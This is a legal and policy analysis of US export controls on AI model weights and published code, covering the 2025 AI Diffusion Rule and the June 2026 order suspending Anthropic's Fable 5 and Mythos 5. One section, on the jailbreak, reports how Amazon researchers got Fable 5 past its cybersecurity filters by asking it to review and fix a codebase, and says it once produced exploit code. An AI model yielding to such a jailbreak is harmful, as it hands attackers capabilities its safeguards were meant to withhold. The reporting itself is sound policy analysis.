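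The United States submitted its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement in time, but the pandemic prevented a formal meeting in 2020 and left too little time for discussion in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control a second time, until January 6, 2023.

The control appears to have lapsed on that date. BIS would have had to publish any further extension, and CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, shows the same expiry date and no later amendment. The entry is still in the regulations, but BIS seems to leave expired entries in place, since the same table still includes an epoxy whose classification was due to end in 2016. Private copies of the imaging software are now probably EAR99, unless another entry covers them.

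The control did not cover published code even while it was in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote loosely that it was making the software "subject to the EAR", but it amended only the list of controlled items and left the definition of "published" unchanged. So a university could post a program with all four features without a license.

### Why only gun files stayed under control

BIS defined the satellite software at least as closely as the gun files, yet left published copies alone, so precision does not explain why it treated the two differently. The intrusion software entry was much looser. It described a technique that attackers and defenders both use, which led researchers to object. If BIS had also removed the exclusion for published code, the 2015 proposal would have reached security tools that people around the world use to protect their own systems.

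How directly code can cause harm explains more. A covered gun file can make a machine produce a weapon with little skill or judgment from the user. The satellite software only helped a user train a model to recognize objects, and someone then had to obtain images and decide what to do with the results. Hacking tools are harder to classify because a working exploit can cause damage almost as directly as a gun file but can also help a manufacturer fix the flaw.

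The history of the items may matter most. When encryption software and gun files moved from the Munitions List to BIS, the exceptions preserved existing controls on posting them. Hacking tools and satellite-imaging software had no such controls to preserve, and BIS has not used an exception to section 734.7 to restrict a kind of code that the government had previously let people publish freely.

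## How did the 2025 AI diffusion framework treat open-weight models?

In January 2025, BIS added an entry to the Commerce Control List for the weights of the most heavily trained AI models. The entry required a license to send such weights to any country if the developer had kept them private, but not to post equally powerful weights on a public website. BIS never enforced the entry and abolished it in November 2026, but its text shows how the agency distinguished published from private models when it wrote detailed rules for them.

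The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration released a week before it left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips. It required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for 18 partners such as Japan and Germany, set quotas for most other countries, and kept a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS controlled both chips and model weights because it reasoned that a country could get an advanced model either by training one, which takes a large cluster of chips, or by obtaining a copy of the finished weights.

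### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. Parameters are the weights and any other values that a model learns in training. The 4 in the code stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classified weights as technical information, although it described AI models as "software programs" in the same document.

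BIS counted the operations in a model's initial training and in all later training, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. In its example of a very simple network, each piece of training data takes six operations per parameter: two to process the data and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters would exceed the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data.

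BIS measured computation because it considered this a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and it promised to consider better measures if any became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with at least that many operations, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

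A developer could not easily stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations by training a small model on a large model's output. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and a fifth of that training uses unpublished data from a closed model that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The total is at least 5.9 × 10^26. If the data comes from an open-weight model instead, that model's training does not count, and the total stays below 10^26 unless generating the data took 10^25 operations or more.

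The license requirement applied to every destination, including allies. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners. Recipients headquartered in the United States or one of the partners could use a new license exception, even for weights they kept in a third country, as long as that country was not under an arms embargo. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online AI policy archive's copy of the rule, lists the security conditions for using the exception. A data center had to store the weights on dedicated devices, limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them, and have no windows in its core server areas.

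The entry also covered weights trained abroad. A "foreign-direct product rule" extends the EAR to foreign items made with certain American technology or equipment. BIS wrote a new one for closed weights trained on advanced chips that were subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large closed model on such chips would have needed a license to sell the weights to a bank in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused. The company would still have needed the license if it had later fine-tuned the model on other hardware.

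BIS did not restrict hosted services, so a foreign customer could use even the most advanced model through an app or an API. BIS wanted people abroad to benefit from the models without holding copies of them.

### Three ways out of the entry

Entry 4E091 did not cover published model weights, however many operations their training had taken. The entry used the definition of "published" in section 734.7(a), and BIS began the relevant note with "In accordance with § 734.7". That wording suggests BIS was restating existing law rather than granting a new exemption, so the note was probably unnecessary for published weights.

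The entry also excluded closed models that open models had caught up with. It did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. The rule based a match on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and BIS assumed the developer would use the most efficient training methods in the public literature. The number of operations needed could rise whenever someone published a more capable model, and each rise would exclude more closed models. BIS specified that improvements in algorithms should not reduce the number.

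The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model were exempt from the controls "even if they exceed the 10^26 threshold".

The remaining exclusion applied to closed models built on open ones. A company may download published weights, train them further on its own data and keep the resulting model private. Without an exclusion, the entry would have covered that unpublished model whenever its total training reached 10^26 operations. BIS excluded such a model unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the matching number.

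Exporters could make these comparisons themselves if BIS had published guidance, or if the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, had issued a technical opinion. Otherwise they could ask BIS to classify the model.

### Four closed models put to the test

Suppose the largest published model is also the most capable, that it took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and that no published method could have matched it with fewer. The matching number is then 4 × 10^26, and 25 percent of it is 1 × 10^26.

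| Closed model | Comparison | Did 4E091 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations | Below the matching number of 4 × 10^26 | No |
| Trained from scratch with 5 × 10^26 operations | Above the matching number | Yes |
| The published model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations of extra training | Extra training below 1 × 10^26 | No |
| The published model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations of extra training | Extra training above 1 × 10^26 | Yes |

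The derivative with 0.8 × 10^26 operations of extra training has had 4.8 × 10^26 in total, which is more than the matching number, and it may well be better than the model it came from. BIS still left it outside the entry so that people could adapt open models to their own uses. Any of the four models would also be outside the entry if its developer published its weights.

The assumption about efficiency matters a great deal. If the published model's developer had trained it wastefully, and published methods could already match it with 2 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of the matching number would be 0.5 × 10^26. All four closed models would then need a license, although the published model would be the same. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* described the comparison point as the operations "needed to train the most advanced AI model that has been published". That is a fair summary of how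 the line could "float upwards", but it leaves out the most efficient methods.

For derivatives of published models, the 25 percent was a share of the matching number, not of the original model's own training. If a company added 0.95 × 10^26 operations to a less advanced published model that had taken 3.5 × 10^26, the addition would be more than a quarter of the original training but less than a quarter of the matching number of 4 × 10^26, so 4E091 would not have covered the result. Another part of the rule did use the original model's training as the base. According to AGORA, approved data centers could fine-tune a controlled model in most countries if the extra training came to no more than 25 percent of what the original model had taken.

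In January 2025, the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 operations set the limit. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations, so a quarter of the matching number would have been no more than about 2.5 × 10^25. A company could add 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, and the result would not be controlled even though the total passed 10^26. If it added 3 × 10^25, it would need a license to export the weights. BIS's explanation of the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, which appears to be a mistake. The figure in the entry itself is legally binding.

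### Publishing from a controlled data center

The rule created another possible obstacle to publication. Data center operators could apply for a standing approval to import large numbers of AI chips, subject to many conditions on security, ownership and use. One condition limited where an operator could store or send model weights covered by 4E091. Read literally, this condition might have stopped an operator from releasing a model it had trained on the approved chips.

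BIS ruled this out in the last clause of the conditions, headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication". Under that clause, nothing in the document should be read to "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" (AGORA's copy has the full text). "Document" most naturally means the list of conditions, since the clause comes at the end of that list, but the entry's own notes had the same effect for weights.

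Unlike those notes, the clause also protects the publication of data and code, so an operator could have released an agent framework, or the benchmark logs it had produced, without risking its approval. But the clause protects only intentional publication, a limit the notes don't have. If an employee leaked a closed model's weights, or a hacker stole and posted them, the clause would not excuse the operator for failing to guard them. It also doesn't settle whether other people could treat the leaked copy as published, a question BIS had already declined to settle in 2016.

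### The code around the weights

4E091 covered only a model's weights, which are its learned values. It did not cover the architecture, which is the design of the model's calculations, or what BIS called "ancillary code". BIS gave two reasons for this. First, basic architectures and supporting code were often already public, or competitors could work them out more easily than they could train new weights. Second, a foreign government with the code but not the weights would have a program that produced meaningless output, and it would need thousands of advanced chips to fix it.

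BIS did not define ancillary code or discuss agent code as a separate item. It did observe that models could increasingly support agents able to act on digital and physical systems, and it warned that someone with direct access to weights might develop agents capable of advanced cyberattacks. In both cases it treated the model as the source of the danger, so it controlled the weights but not the software around them.

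This reasoning is sound when the weights are the scarce part, but weaker when someone can download good weights and lacks only a good agent to run them in. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, made an open-weight model much better at programming exercises by changing only the agent code. Such an improvement adds no training operations, so it would not have counted under 4E091's measure. BIS would have needed a different measure to control agents by what they can do.

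### Why BIS left open weights free

BIS called the exclusion consistent with its "general practice" on published material. It also weighed the benefits and risks of open models and decided that the benefits were greater "for now". Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and governments could examine the models' risks for themselves. Small companies could build products that the leading laboratories lacked the expertise to make. BIS gave the example of foreign-language translation, where small firms had used open-weight models to make many of the best applications.

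It also thought the risks were modest at the time. The most advanced open models were less powerful than the most advanced closed ones, partly because they were trained with less computing power and partly because closed developers had private techniques that produced more capable models from the same amount of computation.

The exclusion for weaker closed models followed from the exclusion for published models. If anyone in the world can download a model, a hostile government has no reason to steal a less capable closed one. Requiring a license for the weaker model would burden its developer without protecting anything. BIS had reasoned similarly about published encryption programs in 2011.

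*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, had recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for the time being. BIS cited the report twice and repeated that the government would keep monitoring the risks and consider how to respond if they grew. It wrote that it was "not today" imposing controls on open-weight models, which left room for imposing them later.

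BIS did not cite free speech among its reasons. A different administration could therefore have weighed the risks and benefits in the same way and reached the opposite conclusion if open models became more dangerous or their benefits seemed smaller. To control those models, BIS would have had to delete the note in 4E091 and also add an exception to section 734.7, like the one for gun files.

### The gap and BIS's answer to it

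Under the exclusion, a company that wanted to sell a controlled model's weights to one bank in Brazil faced a presumption of denial, but it could publish the same weights for everyone in the world, including users in China, without a license. BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights apply at least as strongly to published ones, because publication immediately creates all the same risks. BIS feared that people with the weights could remove a model's safeguards, that escaped copies would be hard to stop, and that a terrorist group might gain permanent use of the model's full capabilities.

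BIS relied mainly on how it expected companies to behave. In its assessment, developers closely guarded their most advanced closed weights, and weights were possibly the most valuable part of a model. A company would not normally give away such a valuable asset just to avoid a license application. Existing open models were behind the frontier and below the 10^26 threshold. The gap was therefore small in January 2025, and closing it would have considerably burdened researchers and small companies.

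That answer depended on companies' decisions about releasing models, which BIS did not control. A company may have commercial reasons to release a powerful model, such as winning users from a competitor, and one such release would be enough to undermine it. The promise to keep monitoring only partly addresses this problem, because people would already have copies by the time BIS observed a dangerous release. Monitoring could help if it showed that a capability was coming and BIS acted before anyone released a model that had it. The reasons for the exclusion were therefore good in 2025, but they only weakly support making it permanent.

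The comparison with open models was also flawed because it was based on the number of operations used in training. A closed developer with better private techniques could have used 3 × 10^26 operations to build a model more capable than a published one that took 4 × 10^26, and would still have been free to export it. BIS itself had pointed out that closed developers had such techniques. BIS also warned about models trained on chemical or biological data, but such a model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, so a license requirement based on computation could miss it. General benchmarks would not reveal whether the best open model was equally dangerous.

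### How the framework ended

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and invited comments until the same date. Its docket listed 67 comments soon after the deadline (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

By then the Trump administration had already rejected the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce it, called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to rescind and replace it. But the announcement could not legally repeal the rule, so 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

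In late February 2026, the department sent other agencies a draft of the promised replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", for review, but it withdrew the draft on March 13, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A US official said that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". It would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Its approach to chips was close to that of the policy the department had called ill-conceived ten months earlier.

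Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the department had ended the rule properly under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove the rule by a special procedure. The department had not treated its announcement as a rule.

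GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (B-337935, May 12, 2026) considered the two parts of the announcement separately. The GAO agreed with the department that the planned rescission was only the start of a process, so Congress had nothing to review yet. It disagreed about the refusal to enforce, concluding that this was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress, because the policy was already complete and applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered.

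The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. Agencies have such discretion, and the GAO had accepted similar arguments before. In 2024, it found that the Education Department did not have to submit a policy that delayed penalties for missed student loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money under that policy, and the penalties would return after twelve months. But the Commerce Department was acting as though the duties in the AI Diffusion Rule no longer existed. It had also told the GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that the policy was an internal matter.

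The decision confirmed that the rule was "legally in effect" until BIS completed a rulemaking to remove it, but did not order BIS to start enforcing it. A company that exported closed weights above the threshold in this period was therefore relying on the government's announced policy, not on a change in the law. Open-weight developers were more secure because the rule's text did not restrict them.

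On November 19, 2026, BIS rescinded the regulations that had put the framework into effect, including entry 4E091, which had existed for 22 months. It did so in a rule mostly about access to chips in overseas data centers, and noted that the government had never enforced the regulations.

Removing the entry written for private weights did not change the legal status of published weights, which were already outside the EAR. Private weights are presumably EAR99 again unless another entry describes them, so most exports of them need no license.

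## What has the government done about AI models in 2026, and did it touch published ones?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using two AI models, and their maker, the American company Anthropic, switched both off worldwide. Anthropic had kept the models' weights private, so the order did not test the exclusion for published material. In November BIS put new limits on Chinese companies' access to computing power. No measure the government made public in 2026 requires a license to post model weights or agent code.

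### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

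On June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a license for a specified transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS keeps the letters private, but Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on June 16.

The letter covered sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's usual online portal and that the license requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it.

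Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*) recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

BIS had used is-informed letters before, mostly for chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the letters typically concern an exporter's dealings with particular customers in China, and that BIS often follows them with public restrictions. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreign person worldwide.

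### Two legal grounds, neither a close fit

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the EAR and a provision of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1).

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR when it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, such as China and Russia. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen with Fable and Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) said the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but called it unprecedented to use this ground to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government could answer that a Russian intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Canada, and Anthropic's difficulty in checking nationality gives that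 answer some support. But Harvard Law Review pointed out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The ECRA provision authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. BIS had never before used it against a commercially available AI model. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had first completed the interagency and public notice process in the next paragraph of the statute and, if not, on what authority it had skipped the process.

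BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the process for license applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may well be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not explain how the department could rely on the emerging-technology provision without following the steps Congress required for it.

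### What the jailbreak showed

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5. The sides disagree about how much the jailbreak would help an attacker.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had used export controls only as "a last resort". Kessler testified that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks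 and not on a phone call, but he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak technique as narrow, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

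By June 30, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with the government and given a more detailed account. It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including several weaker Anthropic models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is known for releasing its models' weights.

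The government has not published its evaluation, so the only detailed technical evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. If Anthropic's tests are sound, the reported technique gave foreign users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Officials may have had a broader worry that a more powerful jailbreak could give the public the abilities Anthropic had reserved for trusted organizations, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. The tests do not settle that concern. Anthropic said nobody had found such a jailbreak, but it expected that someone eventually would.

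### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on June 26 in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

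On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quicker reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

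The government used requests as well as orders. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, it at first limited the model to about 20 organizations the White House had approved, according to Steptoe. OpenAI did so at officials' request but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

A June 2 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The letter was in force for only 18 days, but BIS was still using it as a warning in July.

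### Is using a hosted model an export?

An is-informed letter can require a license only for something that already counts as an export. The order's legality therefore depended largely on what a person receives when they use Fable 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered three possibilities: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model.

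The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. A control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but not ordinary users, since the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer sends a prompt. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep some of those engineers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

The answers reach the user, and some might count as "technology" if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool could qualify, but a recipe or a contract summary could not. To justify a ban on all answers, the government would therefore have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed. Another problem with this theory is that Lutnick put the license requirement on the two models,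 not on any kind of answer. Mayer Brown noted that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

BIS's earlier positions count against the remaining possibility, that access itself is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an export if the foreigner receives no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June. Its 2016 statement that potential access is not a release supports the same conclusion, since a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code.

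The government's best reply may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed export rule excludes object code despite the risk of reverse engineering, so the possibility of extraction alone should not turn access into a release. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much easier to do on a large scale. Even so, distillation produces a different model that imitates the original, and the distiller never receives the original's weights.

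At least one export lawyer, Loveless, called the government's case for the order persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless reasoned that export controls have long covered intangible technology and that it is prudent to stop a deemed export first and argue about the technical merits later. This supports acting quickly against a deemed export, but it assumes that there was one.

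### The bill on remote access and the lawsuit

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clearer authority. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network from a location other than the item's, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

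Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, who sponsored a companion bill, said that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it used in June. The bill is not proof, because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt, but combined with BIS's advisory opinions it makes the access theory hard to defend.

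*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include some language on remote access in the annual defense bill. That language deals with Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. It would not obviously settle whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

Even the House bill would have little effect on published code. It applies only to items within US jurisdiction under ECRA, and it does not remove the EAR's exclusion for published software. Also, a person in Berlin who downloads an agent and runs it on their own computer is not using it remotely.

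A court might have ruled on the access theory under existing law. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. Among other claims, it argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and that the model and its answers were informational materials that the Berman Amendment protects from sanctions. Legion dropped the suit after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

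### Could section 734.7 have helped Anthropic?

The exception in section 734.7 applies only if the public can get the software or technology itself, without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review suggested that the section gave Anthropic "a plausible out", describing it as an exception for software that has been widely disseminated, but wide use alone does not meet that requirement. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but none of them had a copy to pass on. Only selected organizations could use Mythos 5 at all, so it fits the exception even less.

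A better version of the argument starts from the government's theory that answering a prompt releases a model's technology. Under section 734.7, a subscription that any individual can buy is a form of publication. A service open to any paying customer would then arguably release the technology to the public, and the technology would no longer be subject to the EAR. Anthropic would still have had to show that its customers were free to pass on what they received, which would depend on its terms of service. If answering a prompt releases nothing, there was no export, and Anthropic did not need section 734.7.

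If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on a public website on June 9, BIS could not have used section 744.22(b) to require a license for them three days later, because that section covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. This would have been true even though foreigners would have had the whole model, with no filters that Anthropic could update.

### A letter to a developer who is about to publish

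Suppose an American company has finished a self-improving agent and plans to put the code on GitHub next week. The code is still in a private repository, so it is subject to the EAR. If BIS found an unacceptable risk that Chinese military intelligence would use the agent, it could send the company a letter today requiring a license to let a tester in Berlin download the code or to show it to a foreign engineer in Chicago.

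It is less clear that the letter could stop the company from posting the code. BIS said in its 2016 answers that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public, so by its own account the first upload is not a controlled export. The government could respond that those answers are only guidance, and that the code was subject to the EAR when the company received the letter. The text of the regulations favors the company, because section 734.7 has express exceptions for some encryption software and gun files but none for software named in an is-informed letter. To control the upload without this legal doubt, BIS would first have to amend the section, which it can do without advance public comment.

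The company might not want to rely on this reading, because violating a license requirement can bring criminal penalties. Anthropic publicly disagreed with its letter but complied the same evening. Defense Distributed took down its gun files in 2013 after the State Department sent it a letter. A letter that arrives before release could therefore keep code private for months, even if a court would eventually have ruled for the developer.

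Timing also matters because an is-informed letter binds the person who receives it. Once strangers have copied the code, a letter to its author does not stop them from sharing it. To prevent this with a letter, BIS would have to know about the agent before its release. Companies that show their models to the government before release give it advance notice, but a graduate student who simply uploads a new agent does not. The student's code might be outside the EAR even before the upload if it comes from fundamental research that the student intends to publish.

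### What happened to open-weight models

In their June letter, the four House members asked whether models that anyone could download had the capability that had worried the department in Fable 5, and whether officials had judged every model by the same standard. These were reasonable questions, given Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7. A user in Brazil who lost access to Fable 5 under an export order could still use a Chinese model they had already downloaded.

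BIS's main AI rule later in the year dealt with hardware, not models. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in data centers in other countries. BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November as a way to "address remote access to advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

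The rule took effect on November 19 and added section 744.24 to the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

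"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, is rated at just under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers linked to work as one are counted together. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions.

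The rule concerns remote access, but its license requirement applies to shipments and transfers of the chips, which are plainly exports. The remote customer matters only as part of the chips' end use. The rule therefore does not adopt the theory behind the Anthropic letter, and BIS did not have to claim that renting out a computer is an export.

The rule could still affect open-weight models indirectly. A Chinese company that trains its models on rented American chips may have to find other computing power, whether it keeps the weights private or publishes them. But the rule doesn't stop anyone from posting or downloading finished weights. It also removed the unenforced entry for private weights, 4E091, without creating one for published weights.

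Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS might replace one-off letters with a public control in the temporary 0Y521 series, once officials had worked out which technical features concerned them. Every developer would then know what was controlled. The control would not by itself cover published models, just as the 2020 control on satellite-imaging software did not cover published copies. To cover them, BIS would also have to change section 734.7, and Morrison Foerster's list of the November rule's changes includes no amendment to that section.

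Because is-informed letters are private, nobody outside the government can be certain that Anthropic was the only AI developer to receive one. A developer about to release weights or agent code might have received a letter and held them back. But there is no public record of BIS requiring a license in 2026 for weights or agent code that had already been published.

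## What would a rule reaching public self-improving agent code have to say?

No one appears to have proposed a US export rule on public self-improving agent code. The rule developed below is therefore hypothetical, and its draft texts are illustrations.

Several members of Congress want to act on self-improving AI outside export controls. In November 2026, Rep. Greg Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested a "skinny bill" to do it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.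 That ban would apply inside the United States, so a person could violate it without exporting anything. Rep. Ro Khanna planned a separate bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

A milder bill would only have the government collect information. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a plan for federal evaluators to track how well AI systems do AI research and to ask developers for internal figures. The summary mentions no license requirement.

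The closest thing to an export proposal is a white paper from NSPC Batten (2025), a policy center at the University of Virginia. The center observed that code repositories on GitHub "fall outside any licensing regime", but recommended looking for ways to regulate transfers of model weights rather than code.

### The legal authority

Section 1758 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817) sets out a procedure for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the section in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Before the Commerce Department can use the procedure, an interagency process must identify a technology as essential to national security. The agencies draw on public and classified information and on advice from BIS's technical committees, and they must hold a notice and comment period.

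They also have to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would keep it from spreading to other countries. All three factors weigh against controlling agent code. Groups in Canada, Saudi Arabia and China have published some of the leading systems, and American researchers build on the same public code. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) applied these factors to AI software generally and concluded that many controls on it would be ineffective and that agencies have imposed so few for this reason.

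Still, the agencies only have to consider the factors. They could find that the danger outweighs them, and after the Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision on gun files, a developer could hardly use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that the agencies had weighed the factors badly.

Once the agencies identify a technology, the Commerce Department must set "appropriate" controls. These must normally include a license requirement for countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo. The State Department must also propose the controls to the relevant international groups. If a group has not adopted them after three years, the US agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies keeping US-only controls.

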